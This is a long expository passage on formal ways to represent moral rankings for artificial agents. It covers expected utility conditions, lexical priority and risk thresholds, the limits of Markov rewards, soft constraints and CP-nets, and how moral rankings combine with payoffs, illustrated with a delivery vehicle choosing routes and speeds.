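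Continuity also provides a way to find the numbers. Let a trip on which the vehicle hits a child have utility 0 and a trip with no harm have utility 1. If the designers judge that delaying an ambulance for certain is exactly as bad as a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a child, the delay has utility 0.999. A 40% chance of the delay then lowers expected utility by 0.0004, and a 0.05% chance of hitting a child lowers it by 0.0005, so the vehicle should risk the delay. The numbers summarise the designers' judgements about risk and need not measure amounts of goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a utilitarian who ranks outcomes by total welfare could use any increasing function of that total as the utility.

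Each condition restricts what can count as a moral value. Completeness requires the designers to compare every possible mixture of risks to children and delays to ambulances, even though they may have trouble comparing just the two roads. Transitivity excludes cycles like the one among Arrow's three voters. Continuity means that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, could be worth taking.

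Independence conflicts with a common view about fairness. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine and two patients with equal claims to it, and giving it to either is equally good. Independence then implies that tossing a coin between them is only as good as handing the dose to one of them. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both patients a chance. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection to Harsanyi's utilitarianism in 1967. One could reply by including the procedure in the outcome, as Sen does with comprehensive outcomes, so that "gets the dose after a fair toss" differs from "gets the dose". But completeness then requires the designers to rank lotteries that cannot exist, such as one in which a particular patient is certain to get the dose after a fair toss.

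Recklessness raises the same difficulty. Some duty-based theories hold that an act that endangers someone but does no harm is still worse than a safe one. But in expected utility theory, the utility of an outcome can't depend on how likely the other outcomes were.

### When no option is best

A ranking with gaps cannot come from a single number per option, but Sen (2016) argues in *Reason and Justice* that designers don't have to close every gap before an agent can choose.

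Sen describes a man called Ashraf who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anybody, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Sen thinks Ashraf could reason as carefully as possible and still be unable to say that either rescue is at least as good as the other. Ashraf can still rank many other pairs, and would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria. If both rescues are better than everything else he can do, both are maximal even though neither is best. He then has good reason to choose one of them, but Sen says Ashraf can't determine which by reasoning alone.

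Sen calls a gap in a ranking assertive if it remains when the reasoning is finished, and tentative if more information or thought might close it. His example of a tentative gap is Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better. One probably was better, but either was better than starving. Looking for more information is sensible if there is time, but it doesn't help an agent that has to decide now.

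A set of utility functions can represent a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. One option is at least as good as another when every function in the set gives it at least as high a number. Two functions are enough for the vehicle's designers, who can compare speeds on each road but can't compare one road with the other.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Fast on the ring road | 4 | 2 |
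| Slow on the ring road | 3 | 1 |
| Slow past the school | 2 | 4 |
| Fast past the school | 1 | 3 |

Both columns put the two speeds on each road in the same order, but they order every other pair differently. The same approach works for any transitive ranking in which each option is at least as good as itself. It uses one function for each option z, which gives 1 to the options at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. In the vehicle's case, an agent that maximises either column will always choose a maximal option. But someone who saw only that column would mistake an arbitrary choice between the roads for a moral judgement.

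Choosing maximal options can lead to a worse result when choices come in sequence. Suppose Ashraf could save Nineveh together with its museum, and that he can't rank this against saving the thousand people either. He might plan to save the city and museum, switch to saving the people, and then switch again to saving the city without the museum. Neither switch is to an option worse than the one he gives up, but he ends up with something strictly worse than his original plan. He can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one he has already turned down, but then his choice depends on what he turned down before as well as on his present options.

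### Absolute priority

Someone who thinks safety matters more than any payoff may want lexical priority, which ranks options by safety first and uses payoffs only to break ties. If there are finitely many options and no risk, the counting method still turns this ranking into numbers.

Representing a moral ranking with numbers can be impossible when options vary continuously. Suppose safety and payoff can each take any value from 0 to 1, and the ranking uses payoff only to break ties in safety. At each level of safety, an option with payoff 1 is strictly better than one with payoff 0, so their utilities must differ, and there is an interval between them. Intervals for different levels of safety can't overlap, because a safer option always ranks higher. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so every level of safety would need a fraction of its own. There are more levels of safety between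 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no utility function can represent this ranking.

Under risk, lexical priority violates continuity even with only three outcomes, as Shakerinava and colleagues show in a short proof. Let p be a safe trip with payoff 10, q a safe trip with payoff 3, and h a trip on which the vehicle hits a child. Since p is better than q and q is better than h, continuity requires some mixture of p and h to be exactly as good as q. No such mixture exists, because p with probability 1 is better than q, and any chance of h makes the mixture worse than q.

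A large penalty does not solve the problem. If hitting a child subtracts M from the utility, an extra risk of ε lowers expected utility by εM, so a gain of seven units of payoff justifies any extra risk below 7/M. Increasing M lowers that threshold but never to zero. With an infinite penalty, a one in a billion chance of hitting a child and the certainty of hitting one both have an expected utility of minus infinity.

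The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that a ranking which meets the other three conditions but not continuity can still be represented by expected utility if each outcome gets a list of numbers, compared in order of priority. The vehicle example needs two numbers. Hitting a child gets (−1, 0), and a safe trip gets 0 followed by the utility of its payoff. The expected value of the first number is minus the probability of hitting a child, so an agent that compares these lists always takes the lower risk and considers payoffs only when the risks are exactly equal. For example, it prefers a payoff of 3 with a risk of 0.999999 in a million to a payoff of 10 with a risk of one in a million.

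The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach "implausibly fanatical", and the criticism is fair for most real decisions. Two routes through a city rarely carry exactly the same risk, so deliveries would rarely affect the vehicle's choice, and it would stay parked if that were safest. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexical objectives suit only cases where nobody would make a trade-off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

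Ordinary utilities can preserve an absolute prohibition when outcomes are certain, if the value of everything else has an upper limit. Suppose that saving lives can never add more than 100 units and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. Then no number of lives saved justifies killing someone for certain, but enough lives can justify any risk below 10%. Continuity holds, and the vehicle can make deliveries. But the limit distorts other choices. If saving n lives is worth 100n/(n + 100), the agent would choose saving 900 people for certain, which scores 90, over an 89% chance of saving a million, which scores just under 89.

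### Setting a limit on risk

Another response is to keep the absolute rule but apply it only when the risk of violating it exceeds some threshold. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, explains why a threshold seems necessary. If the rule applies to any risk, it forbids almost everything, since almost any act might break a forgotten promise. If it applies only when a violation is certain, it almost never applies.

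*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raises a problem for limits with an example of two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only shooting the skier will prevent it. Your moral theory requires you to shoot people who attack others deliberately, but absolutely forbids killing anyone who is innocent because they endanger others only by accident. Suppose the limit on the chance of killing an innocent person is 5%, and each skier independently has a 3% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either skier but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.97² = 5.91%.

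You could judge each shot separately and allow both. Jackson and Smith then suppose you are skilled enough to hit both skiers with one bullet. This single act has a risk of 5.91%, and it would be strange if using two bullets made shooting both skiers permissible.

You could instead apply the limit to everything you do, and count the second shot as wrong once you have fired the first. Huemer objects that this would forbid almost any criminal justice system. Suppose courts follow a very strict standard and convict only when the chance of innocence is at most 0.005%, one thousandth of the limit. If each conviction carried this risk, the chance of having convicted at least one innocent person would pass 5% at the 1,026th conviction. The standard of proof would also depend on whose convictions count. If each juror has a separate total, two members of the same jury might need different amounts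 of evidence because one of them has served before.

David Enoch and two co-authors proposed applying the limit to each potential victim. Neither skier faces more than a 3% risk of wrongful death, so you may shoot both. In Huemer's counterexample, the limit is 10% and a soldier can end a war in either of two ways, each of which saves many more lives than it takes. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. The limit rules out shooting the man but allows destroying a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%.

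Christian Tarsney defends a limit in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* and tries to show that its level isn't arbitrary. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but you would rather go to a game. The game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5, while keeping a promise is better than any such payoff and breaking one is worse than any. If the probability that you promised is q, painting has probability q of being worth at least 20, and the game has probability 1 − q. When q is at least 0.5, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Tarsney argues that you then have no good reason to go to the game. This argument gives a limit of 50% without multiplying infinite values, but the limit is the same for white lies as for punishing the innocent. Tarsney treats it as a minimum requirement and leaves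 room for stricter ones.

Tarsney also proposes that shooting both skiers involves two choices, even if one bullet carries out both, so each choice only has to meet the limit by itself. But if the only possible shot hits both skiers or neither, there is just one choice, and its risk is too high. You may therefore shoot both with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive, and it seems to me worse than giving up the absolute rule.

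A limit on overall risk can also make gambling worthwhile. Suppose a risky act has a high payoff and an 8% chance of harm, while a safe act has a low payoff. The 5% limit forbids choosing the risky act outright. But if the agent tosses a coin to choose, the overall risk is an acceptable 4%, and the expected payoff is higher than the safe act's. This violates independence, under which a mixture of two options can't be better than both. Shakerinava and colleagues note that agents with such constraints may have to randomise to do as well as possible, whereas agents with lexical priorities need not, at least in the settings they study, which are finite and discount future rewards.

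Huemer's own solution is to give the rule a large but finite weight W and to count a probability p of breaking it as pW. Two risks of 3% count as 0.06W together. If the benefit of each shot exceeds 0.03W, the combined benefit exceeds 0.06W, so two shots that are justified separately are also justified together. The drawback is that a large enough benefit could justify breaking any rule.

### Rewards for separate decisions

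Agents that make many decisions often receive a number for each one, called a reward, and try to maximise the total. This is the usual method in reinforcement learning, in which software learns from trial and error. Some moral rankings cannot be expressed this way, even when there is no risk and the ranking of complete sequences of decisions is simple.

One example is the principle of treating like cases alike. Suppose an agent must approve or refuse each of two permit applications with identical circumstances. Under this principle, approving both and refusing both are each better than approving only one. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for approving the first and second applications, and r₁ and r₂ the rewards for refusing them.

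| Decisions | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Approve both | a₁ + a₂ |
| Refuse both | r₁ + r₂ |
| Approve only the first | a₁ + r₂ |
| Approve only the second | r₁ + a₂ |

The totals for the two equal treatments add up to a₁ + a₂ + r₁ + r₂, and so do the totals for the two unequal treatments. The equal treatments therefore can't both have higher totals than both unequal ones, because the first sum would then be larger than the second. Discounting later rewards doesn't help, because it only multiplies a₂ and r₂ by the same factor. Using lists of numbers compared in order of priority doesn't help either, because adding two higher lists always gives a higher result than adding two lower ones. A utility function on the four complete sequences can represent the ranking by giving 1 to each equal treatment and 0 to each unequal one.

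Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved a general result about such failures. A Markov reward depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on earlier history. They considered three ways for a designer to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies (rules that assign an action to each state), a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, they showed that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is to move around a grid always in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another has two states and two actions, and accepts only the two policies that take a different action in each state. This has the same structure as the permit case, with the actions' names swapped in one state.

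A designer who accepts some extra preferences may be able to express a weaker rule, such as "don't refuse both applications". If the three acceptable sequences must have equal totals, refusing both has the same total, by the sums above. But if each approval earns 1 and each refusal 0, approving both scores 2, approving one scores 1 and refusing both scores 0. This ranks the forbidden sequence last, but it also adds a preference for approving both over approving one, which was not part of the rule.

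Abel and colleagues also tested how common inexpressible tasks are by sampling 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and fewer sets had one when the acceptable policies were less alike. The researchers also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task in a known environment or determines that none exists. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

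*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes exactly which sets of policies can be optimal. A Markov reward determines a list of optimal actions in each state, and a policy is optimal if and only if it always uses actions from those lists. If approving both applications and refusing both are optimal, both actions are on the list for each application, so approving one and refusing the other is optimal too. For the same reason, no Markov reward can make choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. Likewise, a Markov reward that makes it optimal to toss a coin for the hospital's last dose also makes it optimal to give the dose to either patient without a toss.

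*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) identifies the conditions a ranking must meet for a Markov reward to represent it. As summarised in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), the ranking must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference, where γ is the discount on future rewards. With no discount (γ = 1), the fifth condition requires that, for any event e and any two futures s and t, an even chance of "e then s" or "t" is exactly as good as an even chance of "e then t" or "s".

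The permit case violates this condition. Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of two approvals or a single refusal. The other gives an even chance of an approval followed by a refusal, or a single approval. A single decision treats nobody unequally, so the single approval and the single refusal are equally fair. Two approvals are fairer than an approval followed by a refusal, so the first lottery is better, but the condition requires the two to be equally good. Abel and Ho list several ways to specify goals that can express more than Markov rewards, including lexical objectives and temporal logic, which can state conditions on a whole sequence of events.

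The usual remedy is to add memory to the state. If the state at the second application records the first decision, the agent can receive 1 for repeating it and 0 for deciding differently. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) argue that fairness over a series of decisions often depends on history and often needs to be checked during the series as well as at the end.

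*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if the state contains the entire history, every ranking of sequences that has a utility function can be written as rewards. To do this, we give every partial history a score, starting from zero, and set the reward for each step to the new score minus the previous one. When we add up the rewards, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving only the score of the complete sequence. So the obstacle in the permit case is the description of the state, much as the obstacle for the guest with the last apple was the description of the options.

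A complete memory can be very large, since twenty yes-or-no decisions have 1,048,576 possible histories and each further decision doubles the number. Treating identical applications alike requires remembering only one earlier decision for each kind of application, but fairness in sharing out aid or taxi rides may depend on everything each person has received. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older allocations less weight, as a compromise between remembering everything and considering only the present. This makes the problem easier to compute, but someone the system treated unfairly long ago gradually loses any claim to compensation.

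## Writing a large moral ranking compactly: soft constraints and conditional preference networks

A ranking of the delivery vehicle's options fits on four lines because the vehicle makes only two choices, road and speed. Suppose its designers instead describe each trip by twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether the headlights are on and whether the vehicle stops on the pavement. The vehicle then has over a million options, and sorting them takes about 19.5 million comparisons even with the most efficient method. A designer who made one comparison every ten seconds would need more than six years without a break.

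No notation can shorten every large ranking. A million options can be ordered in so many ways that most of the orders take at least 18 million binary digits to write down. Compact notations work only for rankings that follow a pattern. Moral rankings probably follow one, since people hold moral views without memorising a list.

Loreggia and colleagues think artificial agents need compact notations more than people do, because people easily ignore irrelevant details and treat a complex event as a single thing. They also considered training a system on moral dilemmas and their solutions. They worried that such a system might be unable to explain why it judged one action more ethical than another, and that its judgements would depend on its training examples. They proposed soft constraints and conditional preference networks (CP-nets), two notations that a person can read and correct.

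### Soft constraints

A soft constraint covers a few features and gives each combination of their values a degree of satisfaction. One constraint might cover road and speed, and another speed and headlights. Ranking whole options requires a way to combine the degrees from different constraints and a way to compare the results. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues, 2009) uses a structure ⟨A, +, ×, 0, 1⟩ for both.

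- A is the set of possible degrees, with 0 the worst and 1 the best.
- The operation + compares degrees: b is at least as good as a when a + b = b.
- The operation × combines the degrees from separate constraints into one degree for the whole option.

Here + and × need not be addition and multiplication, and 0 and 1 need not be numbers, but the operations must meet certain conditions. The order in which we combine degrees makes no difference. Combining a degree with 0 gives 0, and combining it with 1 leaves it unchanged. Also, b + 1 = 1 for every b, and × distributes over +. It follows that

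(a × b) + a = (a × b) + (a × 1) = a × (b + 1) = a × 1 = a,

so a × b is never better than a. An extra constraint can therefore make an option worse but can't make it better.

Different choices of degrees and operations produce different kinds of constraint.

| Kind | Degrees | + | × | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | false and true | or | and | false | true |
| Fuzzy | numbers from 0 to 1 | take the larger | take the smaller | 0 | 1 |
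| Weighted | costs from 0 to ∞ | take the smaller | add | ∞ | 0 |

Suppose three constraints protect pedestrians, ambulances and the neighbours' sleep. Trip A fully satisfies the first two but wakes the neighbours, so its degrees of satisfaction are 1, 1 and 0.4. Trip B satisfies each constraint to degree 0.6. If the constraints are hard, only full satisfaction counts, and they forbid both trips. If they are fuzzy, only the worst violation counts, and B wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If they are weighted, with a penalty of 1 for each 0.1 below full satisfaction, A wins because its total penalty is 6 and B's is 12.

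Loreggia and colleagues match each kind of constraint to a moral outlook. They consider hard constraints ideal for Kant's duty-based ethics. Weighted constraints suit utilitarianism, because maximising total utility is equivalent to minimising total cost. Fuzzy constraints suit the view that an ethical violation in any part of an option should affect the quality of the whole.

The match is weakest for fuzzy constraints. A trip with degrees of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 ties with trip A, although it also endangers pedestrians and delays ambulances. An agent that must commit one wrong would then have no reason to avoid others that are no worse. This may be reasonable when any failure would ruin the whole plan, but few moral views treat additional victims as irrelevant.

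Weighted constraints avoid this problem and can also include absolute duties, since a violation with an infinite penalty rules an option out whenever some other option has a finite penalty. Their main assumption is that penalties from separate constraints add up, so if waking the neighbours is worse when the vehicle has also endangered them, one constraint has to cover both features.

Loreggia and colleagues ask which properties a rule for combining ethical judgements should have. They think the order of combination obviously shouldn't matter, but find it debatable whether combining two judgements should never give a better result than either one alone. All the structures above have this second property, so a kindness cannot reduce the penalty for a lie. In a weighted system, however, designers can penalize omitting the kindness, which ranks the options in the same order as rewarding it would.

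Degrees can also be pairs of numbers, which leave some options unranked when compared in the same way as the two utility functions in the designers' partial ranking. Loreggia and colleagues see an advantage in soft constraints being able to represent any partial order, since a notation that excludes some orders may only approximate the true ethical ranking. But a ranking without a pattern may need a single constraint covering all twenty features, which would again mean listing every option.

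Soft constraints also require someone to choose a degree for every combination of values. Domshlak and colleagues point out that it is easier for a diner to say she prefers red wine to white than to assign 0.7 to one and 0.4 to the other. Some moral theories likewise rank actions without measuring how much better one is than another. Loreggia and colleagues suggest CP-nets for these theories.

### Conditional preference networks

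When a man tells his wife that a round table is better than a square one, he is comparing tables of similar height, wood and price, not claiming that any round table is better than any square one. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) takes this example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and bases its notation on such preferences, which hold "other things equal".

A CP-net has a table for each feature. The table lists the feature's parents, which are the other features that affect which of its values is better. It orders the feature's values for each combination of the parents' values. Each line compares only options that differ in that feature. The vehicle's moral ranking needs two tables.

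| Feature | Parents | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Road | none | ring road over school street |
| Speed | road | on the ring road, fast over slow; past the school, slow over fast |

A worsening flip changes one feature from a better value to a worse one, according to its table. One option ranks above another if a sequence of worsening flips leads from it to the other. Starting from fast driving on the ring road, the vehicle's tables allow this sequence:

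1. Fast on the ring road becomes slow on the ring road, by the speed table.
2. Slow on the ring road becomes slow past the school, by the road table.
3. Slow past the school becomes fast past the school, by the speed table.

The sequence passes through all four options, so the ranking is complete. It is the same moral ranking the designers began with. They did not have to compare fast driving on the ring road with slow driving past the school, because that comparison follows from the first two steps. The number of comparisons avoided grows with the number of features. Twenty yes-or-no features with at most two parents each require no more than 80 judgements.

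In the vehicle's payoffs, the school street scores higher at either speed, and driving fast scores higher on either road. The CP-net for the payoffs therefore has two tables without parents, "school street over ring road" and "fast over slow". Its worsening flips rank fast driving past the school highest and slow driving on the ring road lowest. They leave slow driving past the school and fast driving on the ring road unranked relative to each other, because the only worsening flip from either one leads to slow driving on the ring road.

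Adding a dependency between the features would not let the CP-net rank the two unranked options, even though their payoffs are 7 and 6. The options differ in both road and speed, so a sequence of single-feature changes from one to the other has to pass through one of the remaining two options. One of those is better than both and the other is worse than both, so no sequence improves at every step.

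### Priorities that the designers may not have intended

The moral CP-net ranks slow driving past the school, which breaks the preference about roads, below slow driving on the ring road, which breaks the preference about speed. Boutilier and colleagues show that, in CP-nets generally, breaking a parent's preference is worse than breaking a child's. Designers who meant only that the right speed depends on the road have therefore also, perhaps without noticing, given the road priority over speed.

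Suppose they think that delaying ambulances on the ring road is worse than driving slowly past the school. Their ranking, from best to worst, is fast on the ring road, slow past the school, slow on the ring road, fast past the school. No CP-net produces this ranking. Fargier and Mengin (2021) use an example of the same form in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* to show what preferences about single features cannot express.

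Priority for parents also has limits. Suppose the vehicle has warning lights, which should be on when it drives fast and off when it drives slowly. Driving slowly past the school with the lights off breaks only the preference about roads. Driving slowly on the ring road with the lights on breaks the preferences about speed and lights, which are both lower in the network. The CP-net leaves these two options unranked because it has no rule for weighing one breach of a higher preference against two breaches of lower ones.

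### Rankings that CP-nets cannot express

*Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (2013) notes that a counting argument shows CP-nets cannot express every complete ranking. With two yes-or-no features, the two tables have at most four lines in total, and each line has two possible orders. That gives 2⁴ = 16 CP-nets, but the four options have 24 rankings without ties. With three features, there are 4,096 CP-nets and 40,320 such rankings.

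Many of the 16 CP-nets don't produce a complete ranking.

| How the two features depend on each other | CP-nets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither depends on the other | 4 | one pair unranked |
| One depends on the other | 8 | complete ranking |
| Each depends on the other, consistently | 2 | two pairs unranked |
| Each depends on the other, in a circle | 2 | every option ranks above itself |

CP-nets can therefore fully express only eight of the 24 rankings, including the moral ranking but not the payoff ranking.

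*The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of two preferences that depend on each other without contradiction. A diner prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, so her choice of wine depends on the food and her choice of food depends on the wine. She prefers either matching meal to either mismatched one, and has no preference between the two matching meals. No acyclic CP-net (one without circular dependencies) produces this ordering. The paper also cites a finding that the share of complete rankings that agree with at least one acyclic CP-net becomes exponentially small as the number of yes-or-no features grows. With many features, most rankings therefore conflict with every acyclic CP-net, even those that leave many pairs unranked.

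Ties can cause contradictions. Suppose the vehicle's designers keep the speed table but consider the two roads equally good, other things equal. Fast driving on the ring road is then better than slow driving there, which is as good as slow driving past the school. Slow driving past the school is better than fast driving past it, which is as good as fast driving on the ring road. This makes fast driving on the ring road better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues warn that a tie between two values is safe only if preferences about other features don't depend on which of the two holds.

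Fargier and Mengin study richer statements that remove these limits. Some, such as "slow past the school over fast on the ring road", compare several features at once. Others, such as "school street over ring road, whatever the speed", leave a feature free. Adding either of these to the payoff CP-net completes its ranking. Designers can express any ranking with statements about any number of features, if necessary by listing every comparison.

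Richer statements can also describe a ranking in less space. Suppose an agent may publish a photograph only if all ten people in it have consented. Eleven statements are enough: one that publishing is better if everyone has consented, and one for each person that not publishing is better if that person has refused. A CP-net's table for publishing would need a line for each combination of consents and refusals, which is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lines.

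Another alternative is a lexicographic preference tree, which applies lexical priority to features. The order of the less important features can depend on the values of the more important ones. Both of the vehicle's rankings can be written this way, with road above speed. Fargier and Mengin show that comparing options in such a tree is fast. The disadvantage is that a more important feature outweighs all the less important ones together, unless designers group several features and rank their combinations directly.

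### The cost of choosing and of comparing

Finding the best option in an acyclic CP-net is easy. An agent starts with the features that have no parents and sets each feature to its best value, given the values already chosen for its parents. The vehicle chooses the ring road and then chooses to drive fast. Boutilier and colleagues prove that this method finds the unique best option in time proportional to the number of features. It also works when circumstances fix some values. If the ring road is closed, the vehicle takes the school street and chooses to drive slowly.

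Comparing two given options can be much harder, because the agent has to find a sequence of flips between them or show that none exists. With warning lights included, consider driving fast on the ring road with the lights off and driving fast past the school with them on. The first is better, but the agent can't show this by changing only the road and the lights, because turning the lights on at high speed is an improvement on either road and so can't be part of a worsening sequence. The sequence that works is to slow the vehicle down, move it to the school street, turn on the lights and speed it up again, which changes the speed twice even though both options have the same speed.

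Searching for such detours may take a long time. For yes-or-no features, Boutilier and colleagues prove that comparison takes time proportional to at most the square of the number of features when each feature has at most one parent. The time is also manageable when each feature has a limited number of parents and the links between features form no loops, even ignoring their direction. If loops that ignore direction are allowed, the problem becomes NP-complete, even when at most one directed path connects any two features. Every known method for NP-complete problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that comparison is PSPACE-complete for CP-nets with circular dependencies, which researchers believe is harder still. Checking whether such a CP-net is consistent is equally hard.

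Soft constraints have the opposite strengths to conditional preference networks. Comparing two options is easy, because the agent only has to combine the preference degrees the constraints give each option and compare the results. Finding the best option is NP-complete in general, but easier in some cases, such as fuzzy constraints whose connections form a tree.

| Notation | Finding the best option | Comparing two options |
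|---|---|---|
| Soft constraints | NP-complete in general | easy |
| Acyclic CP-nets | easy | easy for trees, NP-hard in general |
| CP-nets with circular dependencies | NP-hard | PSPACE-complete |

Loreggia and colleagues worry that slow comparison may be unacceptable when an agent has little time to choose between two options with catastrophic effects. The problem is less serious if the agent only needs an option that isn't worse than the other. Boutilier and colleagues show how to find one quickly in an acyclic CP-net. The agent looks for a feature on which the options differ, but whose parents, parents' parents and so on have the same values in both. The option with the better value of this feature can't rank below the other. By repeating the test for every pair in a short list, the agent can order the list so that no option comes after one it beats. The first option is then maximal,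 which was all that Sen required of Ashraf. The agent may not know whether this option is better than the others or merely unranked against them.

Domshlak and colleagues propose translating an acyclic CP-net into soft constraints so that options can be compared quickly. For the vehicle, the wrong road could carry a penalty of 2 and the wrong speed for the chosen road a penalty of 1. The four options then have total penalties of 0, 1, 2 and 3, in the order of the moral ranking. The road penalty has to be higher, because otherwise slow driving on the ring road would no longer rank above slow driving past the school. The translation preserves every preference in the CP-net but also ranks or ties pairs that the CP-net left unranked. In the payoff CP-net, equal penalties for road and speed would add a judgement that nobody made, by tying slow driving past the school with fast driving on the ring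 road.

### What to do after breaking a duty

People who break one duty often acquire another. A supplier who delivers defective goods must replace them, and a driver who injures someone must help. Philosophers and logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations because they apply only when someone has broken another duty.

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of Cattown, a town of cat lovers that forbids dogs and dislikes fences. A house must have a fence if it has a dog, and must have no fence otherwise. Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has trouble with these rules because something is obligatory in it only if it is true in every ideal world. No ideal version of Cattown has dogs or fences, so there can be no obligation to build a fence.

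The problem comes from dividing worlds into ideal and non-ideal, which leaves no way to rank violations. A hard constraint has the same defect. For example, the rule "never drive past the school" doesn't specify how fast a vehicle already on the school street should go.

A ranking with more levels can deal with violations, and Cattown's rules are easy to write as a CP-net. For dogs, having none is better. For fences, the preference depends on dogs: with a dog, a fence is better, and without one, no fence is better. The result is a complete ranking:

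1. No dog and no fence
2. No dog, but a fence
3. A dog and a fence
4. A dog, but no fence

The fence improves the dog owner's situation, but having no dog would be better still. Calegari and colleagues show that rules of this form are always consistent because the CP-net has no circular dependencies. The vehicle's moral CP-net follows the same pattern. The vehicle should take the ring road and drive fast there, but if it is on the school street, it should drive slowly. To find what it ought to do after violating a duty, the agent holds that duty's feature fixed and chooses the best values for the rest, as it did when the ring road was closed.

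*How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets* (Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues, 2022) switches from ordinary CP-nets, which require a preference for every case, to generalized CP-nets, which allow tables with missing lines. Real codes of rules have gaps. Cattown, for example, explicitly permits people either to have a cat or not, and has no rule about bobcats. The paper represents the permission as a tie and the missing rule as a gap. This doesn't settle whether a resident called John may keep his bobcat. He may if residents only have to choose a maximal option, but not if they need explicit permission.

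Generalized CP-nets can also represent some duties that offer a choice. Suppose Cattown becomes more tolerant and requires dogs to have either a fence or a leash. It can adopt two rules: a dog without a fence should have a leash, and a dog without a leash should have a fence. These rules are consistent, but the two features now depend on each other, so the guarantees for acyclic CP-nets no longer apply.

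From "there must be no dog" and "if there is no dog, there must be no fence", some logicians would conclude that there must be no fence. The 2022 paper acknowledges that its CP-nets don't support this conclusion, because the preference about fences always depends on whether there is a dog. This seems to be an advantage, since a dog owner who drew the conclusion would have a duty not to build a fence and also a duty to build one because of the dog. The CP-net gives him only the second duty, which fits his actual situation.

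## Combining a moral ranking with payoffs and constraints

Once the delivery vehicle's designers have written down a moral ranking, they still need a rule for choosing when it conflicts with the payoffs. Driving fast past the school has the highest payoff but ranks lowest morally, while driving fast on the ring road ranks highest morally but has a payoff four units lower. The only option the designers can rule out is driving slowly on the ring road, because driving fast there ranks higher morally and has a higher payoff.

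### Three rules for one vehicle

Suppose the designers forbid driving fast past the school and otherwise let the vehicle maximise its payoff. Under this hard constraint, it drives slowly past the school and earns 7, although that option ranks only third morally.

If the designers instead give the moral ranking lexical priority, the vehicle drives fast on the ring road and earns 6. The payoffs have no influence here, since this moral ranking has no ties for them to break.

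A weighted sum trades off payoffs against moral value. The designers give each option a moral score, multiply it by a weight w and add the payoff. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from best to worst, driving fast past the school has a total of 10, driving slowly past it 7 + w, and driving fast on the ring road 6 + 3w. The vehicle drives fast past the school if w is below 4/3 and fast on the ring road if w is above 4/3, so no weight makes it drive slowly past the school.

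Scores of 3, 2.9, 2.5 and 0 give the same ranking, but they put driving fast past the school far below the other options. With these scores, driving slowly past the school wins whenever w is between 1.2 and 2. The table shows both sets of scores with w = 1.5.

| Option | Payoff | Even scores | Total | Uneven scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast past the school | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
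| Slow past the school | 7 | 1 | 8.5 | 2.5 | **10.75** |
| Fast on the ring road | 6 | 3 | **10.5** | 3 | 10.5 |
| Slow on the ring road | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2.9 | 7.35 |

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, point out that weighted sums can reach only the convex hull of the achievable results. To see why, suppose the vehicle chooses by lottery, driving fast past the school with probability 2/3 and fast on the ring road with probability 1/3. Under the even scores, its average moral score is 1, the same as for driving slowly past the school, but its average payoff is about 8.7 instead of 7. The lottery therefore has the higher total at any weight. Its total is an average of the totals for the two fast options, so at least one of them must also beat driving slowly past the school. Driving slowly past the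 school can have the highest total only if its moral score is above 2.25, because a lottery between the fast options with the same average moral score then has an average payoff below 7.

A ranking alone therefore doesn't determine the trade-off. The designers could use judgements about risk, of the kind von Neumann and Morgenstern used, to decide whether driving slowly past the school should score 1 or 2.5. Those judgements would not determine w, because the scale of the scores is arbitrary, so somebody would still have to decide how much payoff a given moral improvement is worth.

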